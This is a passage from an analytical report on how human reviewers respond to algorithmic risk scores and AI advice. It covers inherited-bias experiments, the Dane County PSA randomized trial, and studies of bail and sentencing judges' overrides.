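The advice added to the professionals' own preferences without replacing them. Those who said beforehand that they preferred German applicants favoured them to the same degree with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that individual oversight can perpetuate discrimination as well as fail to stop it.

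### Errors that outlasted the software

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether a biased tool still influences people after its recommendations stop, in which case removing it would not be a complete remedy. Volunteers looked at pictures of made-up tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were one particular colour, say dark. Half of the volunteers also saw a label from a supposed AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of 60 samples and always wrong for the ten that were 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. None of those ten appeared among the first few samples, so that people had time to start trusting the labels.

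The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, measured only the immediate effect. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task was easy and the AI's labels had misled the students who saw them.

The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a stage without the AI. These are the error rates on the critical samples:

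| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 2:** AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| **Experiment 2:** no AI in either stage | 6% | 5% |
| **Experiment 3:** AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| **Experiment 3:** no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped receiving its advice. They also made the same error in cases where the AI had never given advice. Both experiments included samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which the rule could not classify. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet seen its advice.

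In the third experiment, 81 per cent of the volunteers said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, but this did not protect people from its influence. Practice without the AI did not protect them either, since those who began alone and did well started making the AI's error as soon as its labels appeared.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again, or may have learned a different rule from the labels. The second explanation fits the result for the half-and-half samples better, because looking closely could not have settled how to classify them. The spread around the averages also suggests that some volunteers copied most of the errors and others hardly any.

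The authors refer to influence "in the long term", but the second stage came straight after the first, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would last a week. A case study by Kwong and colleagues suggests a similar effect in working clinicians outside the laboratory. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, the clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

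The same kind of learning can improve reviewers' judgement when the tool is good. In one of the bail experiments below, volunteers who had seen risk scores for earlier defendants were better at predicting outcomes for new defendants, before seeing the new scores, than people who had never seen any scores.

### Unequal responses to the same score

In the experiments so far, the advice was biased. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, instead looked for bias in how people respond to advice, the case where *s* differs by group. They built a risk assessment instrument from the records of 47,141 felony defendants. It was about as accurate as those in use and did not use race. They recruited 554 members of the public through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to estimate the chance that each of 25 real defendants would miss court or be rearrested. All participants saw the defendant's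 race, age and criminal record, and some also saw the instrument's risk score.

The researchers measured the score's influence by how far people moved from their unaided estimate toward the score, as a share of the distance between the two. Zero means that they ignored the score and 1 that they adopted it. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and White defendants. When it was higher, and so less favorable to the defendant, its influence was greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for White defendants (0.54).

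The overrides also disadvantaged Black defendants. Participants went above the score for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of White defendants, and below it for 29 and 37 per cent respectively. Race did not explain these departures once the researchers accounted for the rest of the file. Participants were adding risk for past arrests and convictions that the score had already counted, and Black defendants had more of them. A judge who sees a high score and decides to be stricter still because of the long record behind it makes the same mistake of counting the record twice.

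The effect was small in absolute terms. Where the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for White defendants, and the 1.2-point difference could be due to chance. The score also made people more accurate, cutting their false positive rate from 17.7 to 14.8 per cent, with a similar relative improvement for both races. The tool alone would have had a rate of 10.1 per cent.

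Later work supports part of this. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested five ways of presenting the score to new volunteers. In all five, a higher score raised estimates more for Black defendants than for White defendants, and in three the difference was too large to attribute to chance. With the plain score, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants. The gap was smallest, at 0.07, when people had to make their own estimate first. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) repeated this version and again found unequal influence, 0.35 against 0.27, but did not find the unequal overrides.

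*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports mixed support for an effect of race on the public's judgements. It cites Dressel and Farid, who compared people's accuracy with an algorithm's and found no such effect. Their finding does not contradict the results on influence, which concern how people use a score once they have one. In several samples, a high score has now influenced judgements unequally by race, but the size of the difference varies so much with the presentation that no single figure would be a sensible estimate for a courtroom.

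### A score can change how much risk matters

Supporters of risk tools usually assume that the tools improve a judge's forecast and leave the court to decide how much risk justifies holding someone. Green and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 members of the public. About half considered bail cases, and the other half considered government home-improvement loans.

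Asking people to state a defendant's risk and then decide would have made everyone think about risk. So the researchers had some participants only predict and others only decide, and showed a score to some people in each group. They used the average prediction for each defendant to estimate the risk that the deciders perceived, and could then compare how people treated defendants who seemed equally risky.

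People who saw a score gave more weight to risk when deciding whether to detain a defendant. When a defendant's perceived risk was 30 per cent, showing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. At a perceived risk of 60 per cent, it raised the chance by 8.7 points. Detention fell overall, but it fell more for White defendants, who had lower perceived risk on average. In a simulation, this added weight on risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

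The loan results were starker. People had overestimated the risk of default, and the score cut their average estimate from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, yet they rejected about as many applicants as before. They had become more cautious, which roughly offset the effect of their better estimates. They seemed unaware of this change, and those who had seen a score expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

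A bail statute may require a judge to weigh liberty against danger, but a printout that quantifies only the danger can lead the judge to give danger more weight, even though no one decided that it should. This is not inherited bias in the strict sense, because it would happen even with an unbiased score, and an audit of the software would miss it.

### From volunteers to judges and officers

None of these experiments tested judges in a courtroom or officers in a targeting cell. Green and Chen defend the use of volunteers by arguing that judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and that behaviour in their earlier experiments resembled what researchers had found in courts. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison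 a better-off one. That result is more relevant to courts, but it cannot show whether the judges changed their estimate of the risk or the weight they gave it.

There are good reasons to expect the effect on judges to differ in size, and perhaps in direction, from the effect on volunteers in the bail experiments. The volunteers had no relevant information that the tool lacked, apart from race and gender, whereas a judge may hear about a defendant's new job or sick child. Volunteers had no reason to resent the software, while some judges dislike the idea that it might replace or monitor them. And nobody went to jail because of a volunteer's answer. In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that experiments simplify the information real judges have. They also find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on actual bail and sentencing decisions, which limits how much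 bias the tools can pass on to judges.

The tasks also differ. In the tissue experiments, participants could see the right answer on the screen if they looked. That is closer to an analyst checking a yellow box around a supposed tank than to a judge forecasting someone's behaviour, because the judge has nothing to look at that would settle the question. The emergency-call experiment is closer to a bail decision, since participants had to guess from a short text whether a man would become violent. However, its clinicians were medical experts with no particular training in when to call the police. The hiring and lending experiment used professionals from the relevant fields, but paid them a few euros to choose between strangers.

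The gap between these studies and real decisions is wider for armed forces. Rank, fear, fatigue and an enemy who may shoot first have no counterpart in an online survey, and they could make a reviewer either more deferential or more suspicious. The studies still show that bias can be inherited by intelligent people doing an easy task, by people with professional experience, and by people who know that the system is flawed. But they cannot be used to determine the value of *s* for a particular court or headquarters.

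### When influenced decisions become training data

Uncorrected flags can become data for later decisions, and human review does not always prevent this. If reviewers accept some of a biased system's wrong flags, the institution records the results as human decisions. Developers then train the next version on these records, treating them as experienced people's judgments, and the new version repeats some of the old one's errors.

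In the illustrative model, this loop weakens the bias if the reviewers' own judgement stays unbiased. Suppose the new system learns to copy the reviewers' final decisions exactly, so that it wrongly flags 18.5 per cent of group A and 24.5 per cent of group B. If the reviewers still switch in 30 per cent of disagreements, the gap in their decisions shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1.8, and another round would shrink it further.

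The outcome is different if the reviewers have learned the bias themselves, as the volunteers in the tissue experiments did. If their unaided judgement has also moved to 18.5 and 24.5 per cent, it matches the new system's skewed rates, and the gap stays at 6 points although the original software is gone. A new system that exaggerated the pattern even slightly would then widen the gap.

An AI can exaggerate a human bias and make the people who use it more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They had a slight tendency to answer "sad". An AI trained on their answers amplified that tendency, and people who then worked with the AI became more biased. In a version without AI, new participants studied other people's answers to 100 sets and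 then judged ten more. They answered "sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, and the bias did not grow as it passed from person to person.

Court tools are partly shielded from this loop because developers train them to predict missed hearings and arrests rather than judges' decisions. But those decisions can still affect the scores through the inputs. If a high score at sentencing contributes to a defendant getting jail instead of probation, the jail sentence will add PSA points at the next bail hearing, where those points will seem to reflect only the defendant's past. The selective labels problem adds to this, because when judges wrongly detain people from one group too often, the data contain fewer of the successful releases that would correct the group's scores.

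Targeting software has less protection from inherited bias, because often the only label available is the analyst's decision. If the analyst confirmed a target after seeing the system's rating, the confirmation partly repeats that rating. A developer who counts it as independent evidence will overestimate the system's accuracy and train the next version to repeat its mistakes. Recording the original recommendation with each decision would show developers which labels the software may have influenced, but not what the analyst would have decided alone.

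## How to tell whether a reviewer adds independent judgement

A high override rate can look like proof that reviewers think for themselves, but it shows only that they disagree with the system. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer overrides it 30 times. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects an error, and overriding a right one always creates an error. If *r* of the 30 overrides are right, then:

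Final errors = 20 − *r* + (30 − *r*) = 50 − 2*r*

| Overrides that are right | Errors corrected | Errors created | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the most possible) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 (typical of random choice) | 6 | 24 | 38 |

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 30. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than 15 of the overrides are right. A reviewer who picked the 30 cases at random would typically correct 6 errors and create 24, raising the total from 20 to 38.

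A low override rate is no more informative than a high one. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors. A reviewer who overrides it five times and is right each time leaves 15 errors. A reviewer who overrides it 30 times and is right 17 times corrects 17 errors but adds 13, which leaves 16. A reviewer who never overrides the AI may have studied every file and agreed, or may not have opened any of them.

The break-even point of one half also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. With *c* again as the relative loss from needless bail, overriding a bail recommendation is worthwhile only if the person would prove harmless more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the time. Overriding a release recommendation is worthwhile only if the person would get into trouble more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the time. If needless bail is a quarter as bad as releasing someone who gets into trouble, these thresholds are 80 and 20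 per cent. Two people who weigh the errors differently can therefore disagree about whether a reviewer's overrides were good.

### Three comparisons

The example compares the reviewer only with the system. A full test compares the errors of a person alone, a person with the system's advice, and the system alone.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Person with advice, against system alone | Does the reviewer improve on the system? |
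| Person with advice, against person alone | Does the advice improve the person's decisions? |
| Person alone, against system alone | Which would do better without the other? |

A reviewer can improve on the system's decisions and still do worse than they would without its advice. Suppose that in 100 cases the system alone makes 20 errors, a judge alone makes 12, and the judge with advice makes 16. The judge adds independent judgement, correcting more errors than they introduce, but the advice has made their decisions worse, and the court would do better without the software. If instead the judge alone makes 20 errors and the system alone makes 12, the same 16 errors mean that the advice helps the judge but the judge's overrides do harm overall, a pattern consistent with algorithm aversion.

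Armed forces can make all three comparisons in an exercise, where the organisers know which vehicles are real targets, but a court has no equivalent record of the correct decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Because of the selective labels problem, a court can count its false negatives but not its false positives, the people given cash bail who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Observing the people who pay their bail does not help much, because the money at stake may have changed how they behaved. Researchers who study overrides in ordinary court records therefore need further assumptions to estimate the false positives.

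Ben-Michael and colleagues get round the problem by randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation. This makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so about the same share of each would stay out of trouble if given a signature bond. Some of these defendants get a signature bond, and the court can see that they stayed out of trouble. The rest get cash bail and are false positives. If showing the recommendation raises the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble by one percentage point, it must lower the share who are false positives by one point. Researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there were.

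The counts of new arrests that Imai and colleagues published from Dane County's trial of the PSA show how the method works:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negative) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
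| Cash bail for a harmless person (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 points |
| All errors | unknown | unknown | −1.7 points |

The total differs slightly from the sum of its parts because of rounding. Chance could easily produce a change of 1.7 points in a sample of this size. A rough 95 per cent range runs from 9 points fewer errors with the PSA to 5.5 points more.

The third arrangement, the PSA alone, is harder to assess because a person made the decision at every hearing. Cases where the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation can't show which is better, since both were right or both were wrong. Among cases without a printout, the judge ordered a signature bond for 195 people for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and later records show how those people behaved. For another 89 people, the judge set cash bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature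 bond, and nobody can know how they would have behaved on a signature bond. In the best case for the PSA, none of them would have been arrested, but it is also possible that all of them would have been.

The data therefore give only upper and lower bounds on the difference between the PSA and the judge, but these can be enough to show which has more false positives. If more than 89 of the 195 people stayed out of trouble, the PSA must have more, even if all 89 people in the other group were harmless. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the bounds by combining both halves of the trial, since the judge set cash bail against the PSA's advice less often after seeing it.

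### The Dane County trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran with the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The DMF is the county's recommendation formula. Court staff gave the PSA printout to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer when the case number was even, and withheld it when the number was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group. A typical hearing lasted three to seven minutes.

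Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the full trial, using only the first case for each person. White men made up 40 per cent of the sample, non-white men 39 per cent, white women 13 per cent and non-white women 8 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these rates of disagreement between the PSA and the person deciding:

| Share of cases | Without PSA | With PSA |
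|---|---|---|
| PSA favoured cash bail, signature bond ordered | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA favoured a signature bond, cash bail ordered | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The 30.1 per cent measures how often a commissioner's own view differed from the PSA's recommendation. It is not an override rate, because no one at those hearings had seen the recommendation. When the PSA was available, the override rate was 24.5 per cent. The printout therefore raised agreement by 5.6 points and removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements, so the override rate alone might make the commissioners look more independent than they were. In the model from the previous section, that would put *s*, the chance of switching to the system's answer, at about 0.19, assuming that the printout never pushed anyone away from the recommendation. The shifts towards bail and towards release almost cancelled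 out, and about three-quarters of defendants got a signature bond with or without the PSA.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly change the commissioner's false positives, false negatives or total errors, whether they counted new arrests, new arrests for violence or missed court dates. The printout also did not clearly help the commissioner choose which recommendations to reject.

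Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the vast majority of the cases, expected otherwise. He told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA was the best tool he had and improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if it proved to have no effect on new arrests, missed hearings or time in jail, he answered, "I'd be astonished." A reviewer's impression of how much a system helps is evidently a poor substitute for a trial.

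One possible explanation is that the PSA mostly changed close decisions. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing at which another official, Asmus, said the choice between a signature bond and $300 cash bail was a close call, then followed the PSA and ordered the bond. If both options are about equally likely to be right, following the PSA raises agreement with it but hardly changes accuracy. The trial did not test this explanation.

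Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results, which cover all 30 months of cases, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They again found a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But 28 per cent of all cases with the PSA led to a new arrest, against 27 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

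Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only somewhat more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave better under a stricter bail decision, while the rest would either get into trouble or stay out of it whatever the commissioner ordered.

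The second explanation makes it harder to say what counts as a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. They acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would require stronger assumptions. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, most of the bail decisions they count as correct did not prevent an arrest.

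### The PSA and a language model on their own

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner's decisions did. The difference in false negatives was too uncertain to show which did better. Results were similar whether or not the commissioner had seen the PSA. His overrides therefore added something by sparing harmless people from cash bail that the PSA recommended.

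Whether this makes the commissioner better than the PSA overall depends on *c*. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100. They found that the commissioner's unaided decisions were clearly preferable when *c* was at least 1.78, meaning that needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. At lower values, the data did not show which was better. Someone who thinks needless bail is only a quarter as bad therefore cannot tell from these results whether the commissioner should overrule the PSA or follow it.

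The researchers also looked for a better way to combine the PSA with the commissioner's judgement. The best rule they found was to show the commissioner the PSA only when the scores for missing court and new arrest were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model, giving it the PSA's inputs and asking it to choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed needless bail much more often than the commissioner, and again there was no clear difference in false negatives. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it did not have the police account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments. The result is a reason not to assume that a language model will assess a criminal record better than a points table, but it provides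 little evidence about what a stronger model with the full file could do.

### Results by race and sex

The commissioner's error rates for white, non-white, male and female defendants did not differ significantly when he was shown the PSA. Following the PSA alone would have led to needless bail more often than his decisions did for non-white defendants and for men, and to a higher total error rate for non-white defendants. The comparisons for white defendants and for women were less conclusive. The PSA's excess severity was therefore clearest for non-white defendants, but the trial did not detect that the commissioner inherited it. He gave way to the PSA in only about a fifth of the cases where he disagreed with it, so any inherited bias would probably have been too small to detect in a sample of this size.

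Imai and colleagues had earlier found hints of a difference by sex. With the PSA, the commissioner seemed more likely to give women signature bonds at every level of risk, and stricter with men who posed a higher risk of violence. He already set cash bail more often for men than for women of similar risk, so this widened the gap. The researchers found no discernible difference by race.

Imai and colleagues rightly call these findings suggestive. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and only 109 people of either sex had a new arrest for violence. The analysis also assumes that the data include everything that affected both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's later behaviour, but the commissioner sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family when the researchers had no record of it. The findings held up when the researchers allowed for modest hidden influences, but the estimates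 for women became very uncertain when they assumed a stronger one.

### Limits of the evidence from Dane County

The comparison of error rates still rests on interim data. The final results make it less likely that a large benefit was hidden in the remaining cases, but they measure what happened to defendants, so they cannot replace the estimates of how often the commissioner was right.

Hanson heard most of the cases, so the trial is much stronger evidence about him than about judges in general. The tool he used may also have sorted local defendants poorly. A reviewer who rightly overrides a weak tool might override a strong one too, and do harm. The county is also unusual because Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies, and both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer attend these hearings.

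New arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, for reasons that also apply to risk tools, and they may also be the wrong test of Commissioner Hanson. Wisconsin law lets a court set bail only as high as needed to bring the defendant back to court. Greiner and colleagues report that the choice between cash bail and a signature bond depended mainly on the risk of missing the next hearing. Counting new arrests therefore partly tests Hanson on a prediction that was not his main aim. Missed court dates are a fairer test, and they show no improvement either.

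The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. Hanson usually mentioned the PSA in open court, where defendants could hear, but there is little reason to think this changed their behaviour. Supervision is a more serious concern. When a case had a printout, the county's pretrial office used the supervision level the printout recommended, unless the commissioner had set one. When there was no printout, the office used its own judgement. If closer supervision prevents missed hearings or leads police to make more arrests, some of the difference between the groups comes from supervision rather than the bail decision.

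The comparison group also wasn't quite a test of a person judging alone. Hanson said that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing part of what it would have shown in cases without a printout. He may have been applying its logic to both groups, much as the volunteers in the tissue experiments kept using a rule they had learned from the AI. That would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it was. Hanson also often asked the lawyers why they disagreed with the printout, so the trial measured the printout's effect on the whole courtroom.

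### How the design of a trial can change the reviewer

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may treat them differently from a judge who always sees them. Judges who want to be consistent might ignore the scores when half the files lack one, but rely on them when every file has one. Judges who can act on only a limited number of warnings might give each one less weight as the number grows. Judges who see the tool make mistakes might stop trusting it.

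These reactions can distort a trial in opposite directions. Suppose a judge's chance of giving way to the tool in a disagreement is *b* + *a* × *e*, where *e* is the share of cases that come with a score. The chance is *b* + *a*/2 in a trial that shows scores in half of the cases, and *b* + *a* when the court uses the tool in all of them. If *b* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.2, the judge gives way in 20 per cent of disagreements during the trial and 30 per cent afterwards, so the trial measures only two-thirds of the tool's eventual effect. If frequent warnings instead make the judge less responsive, the trial overstates the effect.

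Imai and colleagues checked whether the PSA's presence in earlier cases influenced later decisions, and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that this test shuffles the order of the cases but always leaves half of them with scores, so it cannot detect a reaction to the overall share of cases with scores. In simulations based on the Dane County data, they found that changing how often each judge saw the scores could alter the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges react in these ways, so they show how much such reactions would matter but are not evidence that Hanson reacted this way.

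The criticism casts more doubt on the 5.6-point rise in agreement than on the finding about accuracy. Hanson might have followed the PSA more closely if he had seen it in every case. But the PSA recommended needless bail more often than he ordered it, so there is little reason to expect that following it more closely would have made him more accurate.

Raji and Liu's remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see every score and others see none. This requires enough judges for the differences between them to even out, but one commissioner heard nearly all of Dane County's cases. The county also ended its comparison group before the first results came out. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for eligible defendants in custody and no longer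 withhold it at random.

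## What judges do when they disagree with the risk score

The Dane County trial mostly tested one commissioner. In a larger city, dozens of bail judges overrode a risk score thousands of times, and the records show how much judges differ. Studies of sentencing and interviews with court staff help explain why judges depart from a score.

A judge who departs from a risk score may have relevant information that the tool lacks, or may be reacting to something with no predictive value. The judge may also accept the forecast but decide on other grounds, such as mercy or the punishment a crime deserves. Court files rarely show which of these happened. Whether mercy counts as an error depends on the law. In some places, bail judges are allowed to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, but sentencing judges have wider aims.

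### A comparison of 62 bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores defendants from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. The 62 judges released 54 per cent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of the rest, sometimes by setting bail that the person did not pay.

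Lenient judges are likely to release riskier defendants than strict ones, so comparing their results directly would partly measure leniency. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many of those released would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the tool's ranking but used a different cut-off would do exactly as well as the tool.

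Each judge detained some of those low scorers, so the data can't show how those defendants would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem). But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants on average. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the tool.

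The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the plausible range is about 42 to 97 per cent.

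The overall rates support the same conclusion. The court released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. These figures imply that the rate among the people it detained would have been about 9 per cent, so the judges as a group seem to have detained lower-risk people than they released. The 9 per cent figure is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent estimate would change it by about six points.

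In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner spared people needless bail that the PSA recommended. That comparison used the PSA's recommendations with their existing cut-offs. A judge can make better decisions than a tool whose cut-off is too strict and still be worse at ranking defendants by risk.

The finding about the 62 judges held up when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so a focus on the most serious risks probably doesn't explain it. But these judges had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. Judges who hear both sides may have more to add.

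### What the better judges noticed

The better judges did not override the tool noticeably more or less often than the others. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges were better, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Luck does not explain the differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

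Both groups used the facts in the score in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts, and the two models performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information that wasn't in the score.

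Some of that information was in the written report. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a good predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race and gender. They also set cash bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

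These details explain only a little of the better judges' advantage. The misconduct rate under their decisions was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the tool's, but a model that used the facts in the report as well as the score's inputs reproduced almost none of that gain. We don't know what else the judges noticed. Some of the gain may also come from treatment they ordered that kept people out of trouble, rather than from better predictions. The grouping is also loose, because the researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90 per cent chance that the judge did worse than the tool.

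Other evidence also suggests that judges respond to facts missing from the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple rules to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They then looked for decisions that none of the rules that fitted that magistrate well could reproduce. These made up 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate. They checked a sample of these decisions against hearing records and forms. Every decision in the sample involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

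The magistrates therefore usually had some reason to depart from their habits, but the study did not test whether those reasons predicted anything. Habits also varied between magistrates. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

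### Misleading cues

Angelova and colleagues also found that judges reacted to vivid cases that were almost no help in predicting how later defendants would behave. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a murder, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points before returning to normal. The misconduct rate among those released hardly changed. The weaker judges accounted for the drop in releases, and the better ones showed no clear reaction.

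The extra detentions fell almost entirely on non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The tool had recommended releasing most of the people affected. The bias came from the judges' overrides rather than from the tool, and following the recommendations would have prevented it.

The current charge can mislead judges in a similar way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges detained more people across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct, mainly missed court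 dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it applied their rules more consistently.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He found that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's in the cases where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether to replace every decision depended on how bad one considers each kind of error. The 20 per cent is a minimum, so it does not conflict with the 90 per cent in the mid-Atlantic city. Both New York studies simulated an algorithm making the decision rather than advising a judge.

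### Mercy, youth and political cover

When sentencing, judges have aims besides reducing risk, and they may not follow a recommendation based on risk alone. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just above and below the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

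Judges were especially lenient towards young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Marriage and employment also predicted leniency, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

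Some of these departures may reflect mercy rather than bad forecasting, since a judge can know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. But the score led to no clear fall in reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' reluctance to act on one of its most important inputs. They also found that the score left the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders unchanged. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

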